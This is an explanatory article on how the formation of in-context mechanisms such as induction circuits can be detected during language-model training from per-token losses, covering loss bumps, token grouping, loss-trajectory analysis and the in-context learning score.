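# Detecting a new in-context mechanism during training from a model's losses alone

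## What it means for an in-context mechanism to form, and why look for it in the outputs

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). During training, the model can acquire a new internal mechanism for using its context, the text that precedes the token being predicted. The best-studied example is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has already occurred in the same text. Researchers usually establish that a mechanism exists by inspecting the network's internal parts, but they can also try to infer it from how the model's output probabilities change during training.

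### Loss and checkpoints

The standard summary of those probabilities is the loss. At position $t$ of a text it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and a probability of one half gives 0.69 nats. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, would have a loss of 10.8 nats on every token. Differences in loss correspond to ratios of probability, so a drop of 0.4 nats on a token means its probability rose by a factor of about 1.5. Training makes many small adjustments to the network's weights, which together lower the average loss over a large body of text.

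A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in training. Anyone studying a finished run has only its checkpoints, so their spacing limits how precisely an event can be dated. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models on a billion tokens each and saved 30 checkpoints per model. They saved two before the first million tokens, then one per million up to ten million, and spaced the rest further apart. Earlier work had put the formation of the induction circuit somewhere between 64 million and 3 billion tokens. The first public checkpoint of OLMo, an open family of models, comes after about 4 billion tokens, when the circuit has probably already formed, so no internal or external measurement of the public checkpoints can show when it did.

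### Two senses of in-context learning

In-context learning is improvement that comes from the text in a model's context, with the weights held fixed. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, point out that the literature uses the term in two ways. One is few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model completes a new one. The other is the fall in loss at later positions. Token 500 of a document is on average easier to predict than token 50 because the model has more preceding text to use. Olsson and colleagues work mainly with falling loss because it does not depend on a choice of tasks, though they concede that it does not isolate any specific behaviour.

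*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) divides few-shot tasks into extractive ones, whose answer appears in the prompt, and abstractive ones, whose answer does not. In the extractive prompt "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", the right continuation is "pen", which a model can copy from the prompt. In the abstractive prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", the model has to produce "Cairo" without a copy to draw on. Evidence that a model has learned to copy from context therefore doesn't show that it can do abstractive tasks, even though people call both abilities in-context learning.

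### What the model does first

Early in training, a language model makes little use of its context. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared models' predictions during training with each token's overall frequency and with its bigram probability, which is how often it follows the token immediately before it. The predictions first approached the overall frequencies, then moved away from them while continuing to approach the bigram probabilities, and later moved away from those too. This pattern seems to continue with longer sequences of tokens. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites a study of five training runs of a 117-million-parameter GPT-2, in which the predictions best matched the statistics of single tokens, then pairs, then longer sequences, reaching at least five tokens.

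All of this is knowledge about the training data, stored in the weights. A model at the bigram stage predicts "Obama" after "Barack" in every document, and it needs information only from the current position to do so. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with no layers can at best reproduce bigram statistics. With one layer of attention, it can also learn what the paper calls skip-trigrams, such as a raised probability of "mind" after "in" when "keep" occurred earlier. These rules are heuristics that are right often enough to lower the loss but fail on identifiable inputs. Such heuristic-breaking examples can later help show that something better has replaced the rules.

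### The induction circuit on a short sequence

A transformer keeps a vector at each position of the text. The vector starts as a representation of the token there, and each layer adds to it. Attention heads are the components that move information from one position to another. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at that position and every earlier one. The better a position's key matches the query, the larger its attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head then adds a weighted mixture of information from these positions to the vector at the current position.

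Take the sequence A B C A, where each letter stands for an arbitrary token. If the text is repeating itself, the next token is B. The induction circuit arrives at B with two heads in different layers. The earlier one, the previous-token head, attends from each position to the position just before it and copies across the identity of the token it finds there:

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Match for a query "preceded by A"? |
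|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | no |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" | yes |
| 3 | C | "preceded by B" | no |
| 4 | A | "preceded by C" | no |

The later head, the induction head, operates at position 4. The current token is A, so the head's query matches positions marked "preceded by A", and it attends mostly to position 2. It reads the token there, B, and raises the probability that B comes next. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to the start of the text and do nothing. The procedure is the same for any A and B, so unlike a table of token pairs, it also works on random tokens that never appeared side by side in the training data.

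Trained heads follow this scheme closely, though not perfectly. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing heads in two-layer models with idealised versions. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule of attending to exact matches, or to the first token if there were none, recovered about 65%. Matching on the last two tokens instead of one recovered a further 10%.

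The circuit needs two attention layers because, in the first layer, the vector at position 2 holds only B and its place in the sequence, with no record that A came before. A query about A can therefore find position 1 but can't single out position 2. Position 1 doesn't help, because a transformer of this type never lets a position read later ones.

A single layer can get around this only by being very large. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, vectors of $m$ numbers and $p$ bits of precision can solve the task on inputs of length $n$ only if the product $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to $n$. Two layers need only a constant number of heads and a constant width, with precision growing as $\log n$. Their proof uses a sequence that contains $k$ arbitrary bits, each preceded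 by a marker. One marker is a question mark, and the sequence ends with another, so the correct output is the bit after the first question mark. In a one-layer model, the attention score of each bit cannot depend on the marker in front of it. The last position therefore gathers the same summary of the bits regardless of which bit is correct, and that summary must be big enough to hold all $k$. At ordinary widths and context lengths, a one-layer model is a natural control because it trains on the same text but cannot build the general circuit.

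It is easiest to see how such a circuit forms in a toy setting. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer models on sequences of the form A 0 B 1 A, where the letters are images, the digits are randomly assigned labels, and the right answer is the label that followed the first A. The loss first plateaued at $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, where the model gave equal weight to the two labels in the context and was right half the time. The loss then fell abruptly to nearly zero as induction heads formed.

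Singh and colleagues suppose that neither half of the circuit lowers the loss without the other, which would explain the delay before the loss drops. They held selected activations fixed during training and traced the sudden drop to three sub-circuits that each develop smoothly and may produce the drop by interacting. They also found several induction heads whose effects add up, so removing any one of them except the strongest made almost no difference to accuracy. The circuit therefore forms over a span of training, and dating its formation requires choosing a measure and a threshold.

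### The prefix-matching score

The usual internal measure is the prefix-matching score. It is the average attention that a head pays to the token after the previous occurrence of the current token, on a random sequence shown twice. In the form that Şahin and colleagues use, for head $h$ in layer $l$ and a sequence of $s$ random tokens:

$$\text{PrefixMatching}(l,h) = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A^{(l,h)}_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

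Here $A_{j,k}$ is the attention from position $j$ to position $k$. For A B C A B, the length $s$ is 3, and the score is the average of the attention from the second A to the first B and the attention from the second B to C. A perfect induction head scores 1. When $s$ is 50, as in Aoyama and colleagues' work, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014. The tokens are random so that a head cannot score well by using which words tend to go together.

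Scores from different papers are not strictly comparable because versions of the test differ. For example, *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) repeats a 50-token sequence four times, so a head can divide its attention among several earlier copies.

The prefix-matching score also measures only where a head reads, not whether the token it reads becomes more probable. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on their separate test of copying. That head helps with translation, and they guess that later layers process its output further. The prefix-matching score measures the matching step directly and takes little compute, but the whole model's predictions may change earlier or later than the score does.

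### What losses offer as evidence

An output-only test needs a fixed set of texts and the log-probabilities that each checkpoint assigns to their tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes behavioural tests in general as fast, inexpensive and easy to scale, since they require only running the model and comparing its outputs with a reference. Causal tests on a model's internals can require far more computation. Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time, on 10,000 examples for every checkpoint, and did this only for their small models because of the computation involved.

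For a model's developer, who already has the weights, the main advantage of using losses is that nobody has to know beforehand which component to inspect or what its attention should look like. Losses save little computation compared with the prefix-matching score, which takes little more than a forward pass. But that score exists because researchers had already worked out how the induction circuit operates. A mechanism that nobody has described has no such score, though its effect on the predictions may still be visible. Olsson and colleagues argue that this matters for safety because, if abilities can appear abruptly during training, undesired ones can too.

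Outputs alone leave the cause of an improvement ambiguous. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical input–output behaviour may implement radically different computations. For example, Elhage and colleagues mention that some models can perform induction with a second algorithm, which uses position information instead of a previous-token head. They also found one-layer models that imitate induction in special cases. When "Ralph" occurs first as a single token and later as the fragments "R" and "alph", a skip-trigram is enough to predict the second fragment. The improvement in loss on that token could be mistaken for the effect of an induction circuit in a model that has none.

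The reasoning behind every output-only test therefore has the same shape. A mechanism, if present, would produce a certain pattern of losses; the pattern appears between two checkpoints; so the mechanism formed between them. As a deduction this is invalid, because something else may have produced the pattern. As evidence it can be weak or strong, and Bayes' rule says how strong:

$$\frac{P(\text{formed} \mid \text{pattern})}{P(\text{not formed} \mid \text{pattern})} = \frac{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{formed})}{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{not formed})} \times \frac{P(\text{formed})}{P(\text{not formed})}$$

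Suppose, for illustration, that a pattern appears in 90% of cases where the mechanism has formed and in 30% of cases where it has not. Seeing the pattern then triples the odds that the mechanism has formed. Much of the work in designing a test is lowering the 30% by choosing inputs on which only that mechanism would help.

The value of such a test depends on how early and how reliably it responds. The losses may leave their earlier trend before the internal measure does, at the same time, or only once the circuit is complete, which is too late for a warning. Reliability depends on how often the loss pattern appears without the mechanism and how often the mechanism forms without producing the pattern.

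## Changes in average loss and in the loss on individual tokens

### The bump in the average curve

Every training run already records the average loss, which makes it the cheapest place to look for a new mechanism. The average usually falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, so its curve is convex. For three equally spaced points in training, convexity means that

$$\bar L(t-\Delta) - 2\bar L(t) + \bar L(t+\Delta) \ge 0$$

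where $\bar L(t)$ is the average loss at time $t$. Olsson and colleagues found one exception in their transformers with more than one layer. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the loss fell visibly faster than it did just before or just after. They call this stretch the bump, and it was the only part of training in which the curve was not convex. For their large models it came 1–2% of the way through.

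One-layer models had no bump. Among the small models, the loss of the deeper ones first separates from that of the one-layer model at the bump. This would be expected if the induction circuit caused the bump, but a one-layer model also lacks every other mechanism that needs heads in two layers. Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that the models may learn at this point how to combine layers in general, with induction heads as one result among several.

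They also noticed that the loss fell more slowly in small models than in large ones before the bump, and faster afterwards. They have no explanation for this, and the comparison needs models of several sizes, so it is little use to someone watching a single run.

The choice of horizontal axis affects what counts as a bump. Olsson and colleagues plotted those slopes against the logarithm of the number of training tokens, as is common. A loss that decays exponentially is convex when plotted against tokens, but on a logarithmic axis it starts flat, drops and flattens again. Anyone testing for convexity therefore has to choose the axis beforehand.

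The spacing of checkpoints also matters. Olsson and colleagues saved their small models every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens, so the window contains about 50 checkpoints. They saved their large models only each time the number of steps doubled. For most of those models, consecutive checkpoints came at 2.15, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, and only the second falls inside the window. A log of the training loss at every step has no gaps, but it is noisier because each step uses different text.

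### How the average dilutes a change

Most mechanisms leave no visible mark on the average. If a mechanism changes the loss by $d$ nats on a fraction $p$ of tokens and leaves the rest alone, the average changes by

$$\Delta \bar L = p\,d$$

| Share of tokens affected | Change on those tokens (nats) | Change in the average (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 31.7% | −0.4 | −0.127 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −0.4 | −0.0004 |
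| 1 in 1,000 | −3 | −0.003 |

The first row uses a count by Şahin and colleagues, who found that copying what followed an earlier match would correctly predict 13.2 billion of their 41.7 billion training tokens. That share is better read as an upper bound on $p$ for the induction circuit, since a model can predict some of those tokens without copying, as with "Obama" after "Barack". Few mechanisms affect nearly as many tokens. Olsson and colleagues remark, for example, that the emergence of arithmetic would be microscopic on the loss curve.

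The size of $d$ is also limited, because a loss cannot fall below zero. A token that the model already predicts with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 nats and can improve by no more than that. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens for models of several sizes from Pythia, an open family of language models. Losses near zero were by far the most common but contributed little to the average, most of which came from tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 nats. A mechanism that only improves predictions that are already good will therefore hardly change the average, even if it affects many tokens.

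Speed counts as much as size. Suppose that the effect of the mechanism grows along an S-shaped logistic curve with time scale $w$ (so that it goes from 10% to 90% complete in about $4.4w$), on top of a background loss with curvature $c$. The average becomes non-convex only if

$$0.096\,\frac{p\,|d|}{w^2} > c$$

where 0.096 is the greatest curvature of the standard logistic curve. If the mechanism takes twice as long to form, it produces a quarter of the curvature. Even a widespread mechanism can therefore form without a bump if it forms slowly.

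Random variation also hides small effects. Suppose the loss on each of 10,000 evaluation tokens varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, independently of the others. The average change then has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.005$ nats. A drop of 0.127 nats is about 25 times the standard error and easy to detect, but a drop of 0.0004 nats is less than a tenth of it. Someone who knew which ten tokens the rare mechanism affects could average the loss on those alone. The standard error of that average is larger, 0.16 nats, but the drop is the full 0.4 nats, or 2.5 standard errors. Restricting the average to the affected tokens improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $1/\sqrt{p}$, about 32 here.

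Enlarging the evaluation set would help little. A change of 0.0004 nats in average loss would reach two standard errors only with more than six million tokens, and it would still be much smaller than the ordinary decline in loss during training.

Michaud and colleagues built a theory on this dilution. They suppose that a model learns discrete skills, which they call quanta, in order of how often the training text calls for them. If the $k$-th skill helps on a fraction $p_k$ of tokens, proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and lowers the loss there from $b$ to $a$, then after $n$ skills the average loss is approximately

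$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function, which here makes the fractions add up to 1. Every skill arrives as a jump, but the sum is a smooth power law.

They checked this on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. In each one, the network had to predict whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. They set $\alpha = 0.4$, so the most common subtask makes up about 35% of examples and the hundredth most common about one in 1,800. The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell smoothly.

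When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia language models of increasing size, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes rather than at just one. They interpret this as several skills each contributing a little to the same prediction. They also acknowledge that the underlying learning might be gradual, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

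*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) examines the same idea over the course of training, using loss trajectories for a million tokens of real text. In the plotted trajectories, the loss on a token drops from a higher to a lower level within a limited part of training, and these drops are spread across the whole run. However, the plotted examples were five from each tenth of training, selected for an especially strong signal. They show that localised drops occur while the average loss changes smoothly, but not how common such drops are.

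### Subtracting losses token by token

If the average hides most changes, the natural remedy is to keep the tokens apart. The procedure needs only the probabilities that each checkpoint assigns:

1. Fix an evaluation set of text that the model does not train on, and use the same tokens in the same contexts throughout.
2. Record the loss $L_i(t)$ on every token $i$ at every checkpoint $t$.
3. For two checkpoints $t_1$ and $t_2$, subtract: $\Delta_i = L_i(t_2) - L_i(t_1)$. A negative value is an improvement.
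4. Rank the tokens by $\Delta_i$ and read the text around those at both ends of the list.
5. Group all the tokens by a property of their context, and average $\Delta_i$ within each group.

For induction, the property that matters is what happened the last time the preceding token appeared:

| Group | The preceding token... | Expected effect of an induction circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequence | has occurred before, followed by the same token as now | loss falls |
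| New continuation | has occurred before, but followed by something else | loss rises |
| No repetition | has not occurred before | no direct effect |

In practice, the rule must also specify in advance which group a case belongs to when a token had two different successors earlier in the text. The rule can also be stricter. To filter out tokens that induction could predict, Michaud and colleagues required the two preceding tokens to match as well, and they describe even that as not very comprehensive.

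Ranking is a way to find a hypothesis when nobody knows what changed, and grouping is a way to test it, preferably on text that wasn't used to find it. The induction work began with ranking. According to the contributions statement in the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Chris Olah first noticed the bump in a two-layer model, then looked at which aspects of the per-token loss changed most across it, which led him to connect it to in-context learning.

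*Rho-1* (2024) sorts tokens by their individual loss curves. It fits a straight line to each token's loss, measured after every billion tokens of training, and compares the two ends of the line. Tokens whose fitted loss falls by more than 0.2 nats form one category, and those whose fitted loss rises by more than 0.2 nats form another. The rest are classed as persistently high or persistently low. This classification is convenient but discards the timing of changes, because a steady decline and a sudden drop halfway through training can have the same fitted line.

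*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) uses stricter criteria to pick out tokens whose perplexity (the exponential of the loss) stagnates, rises or falls. The tokens that met none of the criteria followed different trends in models of different sizes. Sorting tokens by the shape of their loss curves is also circular as evidence of a mechanism, because a group selected for falling loss will have a falling average whatever the cause. Grouping tokens by context avoids this problem because the groups depend only on the text.

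### The Dursleys and Mrs Potter

Olsson and colleagues illustrate the method on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, comparing a model from the start of the phase change with one from its end. The loss changed mostly on tokens that occur several times in the passage. "The Dursleys" appears repeatedly and is split into four tokens, the last of which is "leys". The loss on "leys" fell sharply as the model became able to copy it from an earlier occurrence.

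The loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" went up. "Mrs" had already appeared twice in the passage, followed by "Dursley" both times, and the later model wrongly predicted the "D" of "Dursley" again.

A simple calculation accounts for both changes. Suppose that the new circuit moves a share $\lambda$ of the probability onto whatever token came next last time, and scales down everything else to make room. A token that previously had probability $q$ now has

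$$q' = (1-\lambda)\,q + \lambda \quad\text{if the text repeats,}\qquad q' = (1-\lambda)\,q \quad\text{if it does not.}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $q = 0.01$, copying changes the loss from 4.61 nats to 0.68 if the text repeats and to 5.30 if it doesn't. This is a decrease of nearly 4 nats or an increase of 0.69, so copying lowers the loss on average if it is right more than about 15% of the time. Training can therefore favour a mechanism that makes some predictions reliably worse. In the average loss, the increases on tokens like "Potter" cancel part of the decreases on tokens like "leys".

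The increased loss on "Potter" is more informative than the reduced loss on "leys", because almost everything else that happens in training lowers losses. Learning more about names, seeing more fiction or getting better at spelling out rare words could each lower the loss on "leys" without an induction circuit. The model might also have seen this famous paragraph in its training data, but memorising it would have lowered the loss on "Potter" too.

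A cruder form of copying does not explain the error well either, because the error depends specifically on what followed "Mrs" earlier in the passage. Olsson and colleagues note that even one-layer models have heads that make tokens from the context more likely in general. But the words just before "Mrs Potter" are "the Potters", so such a head could well have made "Potter" more likely too, depending on how the tokenizer splits "Potters".

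In terms of Bayes' rule, a pattern that includes the worsening is less likely to appear when no circuit has formed. Suppose an improvement on repeated tokens would by itself triple the odds that the circuit has formed. If that improvement occurs together with a rise in loss on new continuations in 80% of cases with the circuit and 5% without it, seeing both multiplies the odds by 16. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any mechanism whose mistakes can be predicted. The prediction has to be made before checking the losses, because some tokens get worse between any two checkpoints and it is easy to think of a reason afterwards.

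This evidence comes from a single paragraph of text, and Olsson and colleagues call it anecdotal. A proper test would average over many new continuations from many documents.

### The turn in the loss trajectory

Olsson and colleagues also looked for a way to follow the losses on all 10,000 tokens at once, because a list of 10,000 loss changes is hard to take in. They took 10,000 examples of 512 tokens each and picked one random position in each, keeping the same positions for every model and checkpoint. This gave them a vector of 10,000 losses for each checkpoint. Because each example contributes only one token, a single odd document cannot dominate the result.

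They then applied principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising long vectors with a few numbers. It subtracts the average vector $\bar v$ and finds the direction $u_1$ along which the checkpoints differ most, then the direction $u_2$, perpendicular to the first, that captures the most of what remains. Each checkpoint $v$ gets two coordinates:

$$z_1 = (v-\bar v)\cdot u_1, \qquad z_2 = (v-\bar v)\cdot u_2$$

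Plotting the checkpoints in order gives a path that shows how a model's predictions changed during training. Olsson and colleagues analysed several models together so that the models' paths share the same axes. The path turned abruptly during the phase change for models with more than one layer, but not for the one-layer model.

The path is straight as long as the losses on all tokens keep changing in the same proportions. If they all start to fall twice as fast, the checkpoints lie further apart on the same line. The path turns only when those proportions change, as they did when the model's predictions of "leys" improved relative to its predictions of "Potter". A turn is therefore somewhat better evidence of a new way of predicting than a faster fall in the average loss.

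The turn is worth attention because it is abrupt and does not appear in the one-layer model. A gentle curve would mean little, since gradual drift often looks curved in such plots because the second component captures variation that the first does not.

The two-dimensional picture still shows widespread changes more readily than changes on a few tokens. Suppose that between two checkpoints the loss on each of 10,000 tokens drifts by 0.1 nats. The drift vector has length $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.1^2} = 10$. A change of 0.4 nats on 31.7% of the tokens has a length of about 23 and would stand out. The same change on ten tokens has a length of 1.3, and principal component analysis would probably leave it out of the first two components. Opposite changes do not cancel as they do in the average, so a change on a few tokens is less diluted here, but it can still be missed. The early part of training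 can also dominate the picture, because models with the vocabulary that Olsson and colleagues used start out near 11 nats on every token. If the analysis includes the first large drop, that drop accounts for much of the variation.

The plot also doesn't identify the mechanism. It reduces 10,000 dimensions to two, so two unrelated changes can look alike. Someone who sees a turn in the plot still has to check the losses on individual tokens to find out what happened.

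Olsson and colleagues also used the full vectors directly. They subtracted the losses at the start of the phase change from those at the end and scaled the result to length 1, which gives what they call the before-and-after vector, $u$. In the small models they then removed each attention head $h$ in turn and compared the effect with $u$:

$$s_h = u \cdot (v_{\text{without } h} - v)$$

The score was negative for induction heads, which means that removing them partly undid the change in predictions that occurred during the phase change. Computing $u$ requires only losses, but the comparison requires access to the model's internals. The comparison is far stronger evidence than the turn because it links that change in losses to specific heads. The start and end points of the window came from the slope of the in-context learning score, which measures how much later tokens benefit from context,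 so the window was not identified independently from the loss vectors.

### Grouping tokens without labels chosen beforehand

Context groups work for induction because researchers knew what the circuit does. To find a mechanism that nobody has thought of, it would be better to group tokens without choosing the groups in advance. The obvious way to do this from the model's outputs alone is to treat each token's loss over the whole training run as a curve and cluster the curves that fall at the same time.

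In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tested clustering of loss curves as a baseline on a task where they knew the skills involved. They trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and tracked the losses on 5,000 output digits. The task requires handling each digit position and carrying a 1 from the column to the right. The clusters largely recovered the digit positions, which the model learns at clearly different times, but not carrying. In the best cluster, 51.4% of the tokens involved a carry, close to the 45% to 50% expected in the tens and hundreds columns if the digits are random.

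Their own method, POLCA (projection oriented loss change allocation), divides each change in loss among directions in the space of the model's weights. To a first approximation, the loss on token $i$ changes between two successive checkpoints by

$$L_i(t+1) - L_i(t) \approx \sum_b g_{i,b}(t)\,m_b(t)$$

Here $m_b(t)$ is how far training moved the weights along direction $b$, and $g_{i,b}(t)$ is the slope of the loss on this token in that direction. The full version adds a term for curvature. Kangaslahti and colleagues choose the directions in which the average loss curves most sharply at successive checkpoints, computing them from the loss's second derivatives. For each direction, they add up each token's share of the change along it over time and cluster the resulting curves. Because each direction is clustered separately, a token that needs two skills can belong to two groups.

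| Curves that were clustered | What they require | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on each token | outputs only | 0.514 | 0% |
| Change in loss on each token | outputs only | 0.524 | 0% |
| Loss change divided among single weights | gradients and weights | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | gradients, weights and curvature | 0.902 | 3.1% |
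| POLCA | gradients, weights and curvature | 0.973 | 35.5% |

Here, a breakthrough counts as late if it is dated after step 1,000, by which time the average loss had levelled off. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a second difference, like the one in the test for convexity, is greatest. For a falling loss, that is where the drop levels off, so finding the onset would require the minimum instead.

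The comparison favors POLCA somewhat more than it appears to. The first two rows report the best cluster from a single clustering, whereas POLCA could search 50 directions for a good one, and Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the clustering settings based on their performance on this same task. The random directions are a useful control because they offered a similar number of chances. They came close to POLCA on carries but found far fewer late breakthroughs, so the choice of directions clearly mattered for finding those.

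The result is discouraging for anyone limited to a model's outputs. Kangaslahti and colleagues report that the loss curves for carrying are hard to tell apart even with correct token labels, so a better clustering algorithm might not have helped. For a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, clusters of plain loss curves revealed breakthroughs only very early in training, and the only skill they revealed was continuing a noun that spans several tokens.

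POLCA found many more groups there, including pairs that moved in opposite directions. Along one direction, noun phrases that rename the preceding noun moved opposite to similar-looking noun phrases that do not, such as items in a list. This resembles the opposition between "leys" and "Potter". However, the method drops any token whose share of the loss rises overall along the direction being analyzed, which removed about half of the tokens on average. Someone looking for a mechanism by its characteristic mistakes would want to keep those tokens.

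Michaud and colleagues had earlier grouped tokens by their gradients, which measure how the loss on each token would respond to small changes in the weights inside the model's layers. If two tokens have similar gradients, the model probably predicts them with the same internal parts. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model already predicted well, with losses below 0.1 nats, and divided them into 400 clusters. Many clusters were coherent, including one for continuing a numbered sequence.

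This procedure needs the model's weights, and it works on a single trained model, so it doesn't show when a skill appeared. Michaud and colleagues also left out the tokens that induction could predict, partly because these were so common and partly because early experiments had trouble clustering them together.

### Noise, schedules and multiple comparisons

The loss on a single token fluctuates between checkpoints even when nothing of interest is happening. The simplest measure of this noise is the typical size of $\Delta_i$ between neighbouring checkpoints before the suspected event. Averaging several checkpoints on each side of the event also helps, because ranking tokens by a single difference favours those that happened to have an unusually high loss the first time, and their apparent improvement shrinks on a second measurement. When estimating the error of a group average, resampling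 whole documents is safer than resampling single tokens, since a model that improves on one "Dursley" will usually improve on the next one in the same document.

Separate training runs are the best guard against mistaking noise for a sharp drop, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge about their own curves for single tokens. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) has a suitable design, with five runs, 222 checkpoints per run, and learning curves for a million tokens in context. The checkpoints are 100 steps apart at first and 25,000 apart at the end, so they are closest together when the predictions change fastest. Olsson and colleagues had only one run per model. Most of their models saw the same text in the same order, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. However, the team found the same phase change in small models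 trained only on books, so a particular stretch of text is unlikely to have caused it.

Changes to the training settings can also bend the curve. Olsson and colleagues reduced weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small, after about 5 billion tokens of training their small models. A slight kink appears in every model's loss curve at exactly that step, as one would expect from an outside cause, and it comes after the phase change. They had also raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens. They do not think either change caused the bump, and the one-layer models are evidence for this view because they had the same schedule but no bump.

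In a single run without such a comparison, it helps to subtract one group of tokens from another:

$$D = \overline{\Delta}_{\text{repeated}} - \overline{\Delta}_{\text{not repeated}}$$

A setting that improves all predictions by the same amount cancels out of $D$. This works only if the groups are otherwise alike, particularly in how rare their tokens are and how high their initial losses were. For example, repeated tokens in ordinary text include many names, and the loss on names may fall at a different rate from the loss on other tokens.

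With so many comparisons, some tokens will show large changes by chance. If the changes follow a normal distribution, about 27 of 10,000 tokens will move by more than three standard deviations at each checkpoint, which adds up to more than 5,000 such changes over 200 checkpoints. Anyone who reads through them will find tokens that seem to have something in common. A stricter threshold shortens the list, but it also discards weak effects that many tokens share. It is usually better to find a group of tokens in half of the documents and test it on the other half, or to choose the group and predict the direction of change before looking at the data. For example, testing whether loss falls on repeated sequences and rises on new continuations takes two comparisons instead of 10,000.

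## The gap between early-token and late-token loss

The best-known comparison between groups of tokens sorts them by their position in the text. It is the in-context learning score, or ICL score:

$$S = \bar L_{50} - \bar L_{500}$$

Here $\bar L_t$ is the average loss at position $t$ over many texts, so a higher score means a larger gain from context.

Olsson and colleagues computed the score on the same 512-token texts as their loss vectors, and say they chose the two positions "somewhat arbitrarily". Token 500 is near the end of the text and token 50 is near the start, but the first 50 tokens are usually enough to identify the language and the kind of document. The score therefore leaves out most of the improvement in prediction that comes from the first few dozen tokens.

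Comparing scores across papers requires checking the order of subtraction, which determines the sign. Olsson and colleagues use both orders in the same paper, so a score of 0.4 in one passage corresponds to −0.4 in another. Şahin and colleagues call the measure the token-loss difference and subtract the late loss from the early one, as here.

### How a new mechanism moves the score

Suppose that a mechanism lowers the loss by $g_t$ nats on a fraction $p_t$ of the tokens at position $t$. The score then changes by

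$$\Delta S = p_{500}\,g_{500} - p_{50}\,g_{50}$$

The mechanism raises the score only if it helps more at token 500 than at token 50. An induction circuit should help more at token 500 because there is more preceding text to match. Olsson and colleagues compare the circuit to a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which predicts from the most similar earlier case and improves with more cases.

Suppose that copying the token that followed an earlier match would correctly predict 10% of tokens at position 50 and 35% at position 500. Suppose also that the circuit lowers the loss on those tokens from 3.0 to 1.8 nats and leaves the loss on all other tokens at 3.5 nats.

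| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | ICL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the circuit forms | 3.45 | 3.33 | 0.13 |
| After | 3.33 | 2.91 | 0.43 |

The score rises by 0.30 nats, less than the 0.42-nat fall in loss at token 500, but other improvements in the model affect the score much less. When a model gets better at spelling rare words, its loss falls at both positions, and most of that improvement cancels in the difference. Most of the early progress from single-token statistics to pairs and short sequences also cancels, because a rule that needs only the last few tokens works as well at position 50 as at position 500.

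The same cancellation hides some mechanisms that do use context. If a model learns to recognise a document's language from its first sentence, it gets the full benefit by token 50, so the loss falls equally at both positions and the score doesn't change.

### Averaged windows and slopes

A score computed from only two token positions is noisy. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average at each position over 10,000 texts has a standard error of 0.03 nats, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.04 nats. Using the same texts at every checkpoint removes much of this error from comparisons over time, since a set of tokens at position 500 that is unusually hard to predict at one checkpoint stays hard at the others.

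*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) averages the loss over positions 40 to 60 and over positions 490 to 510 to smooth out spikes at single positions. With 21 positions in each window, the standard error in the example would fall to about 0.01 nats if the tokens were independent. The actual reduction is smaller because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

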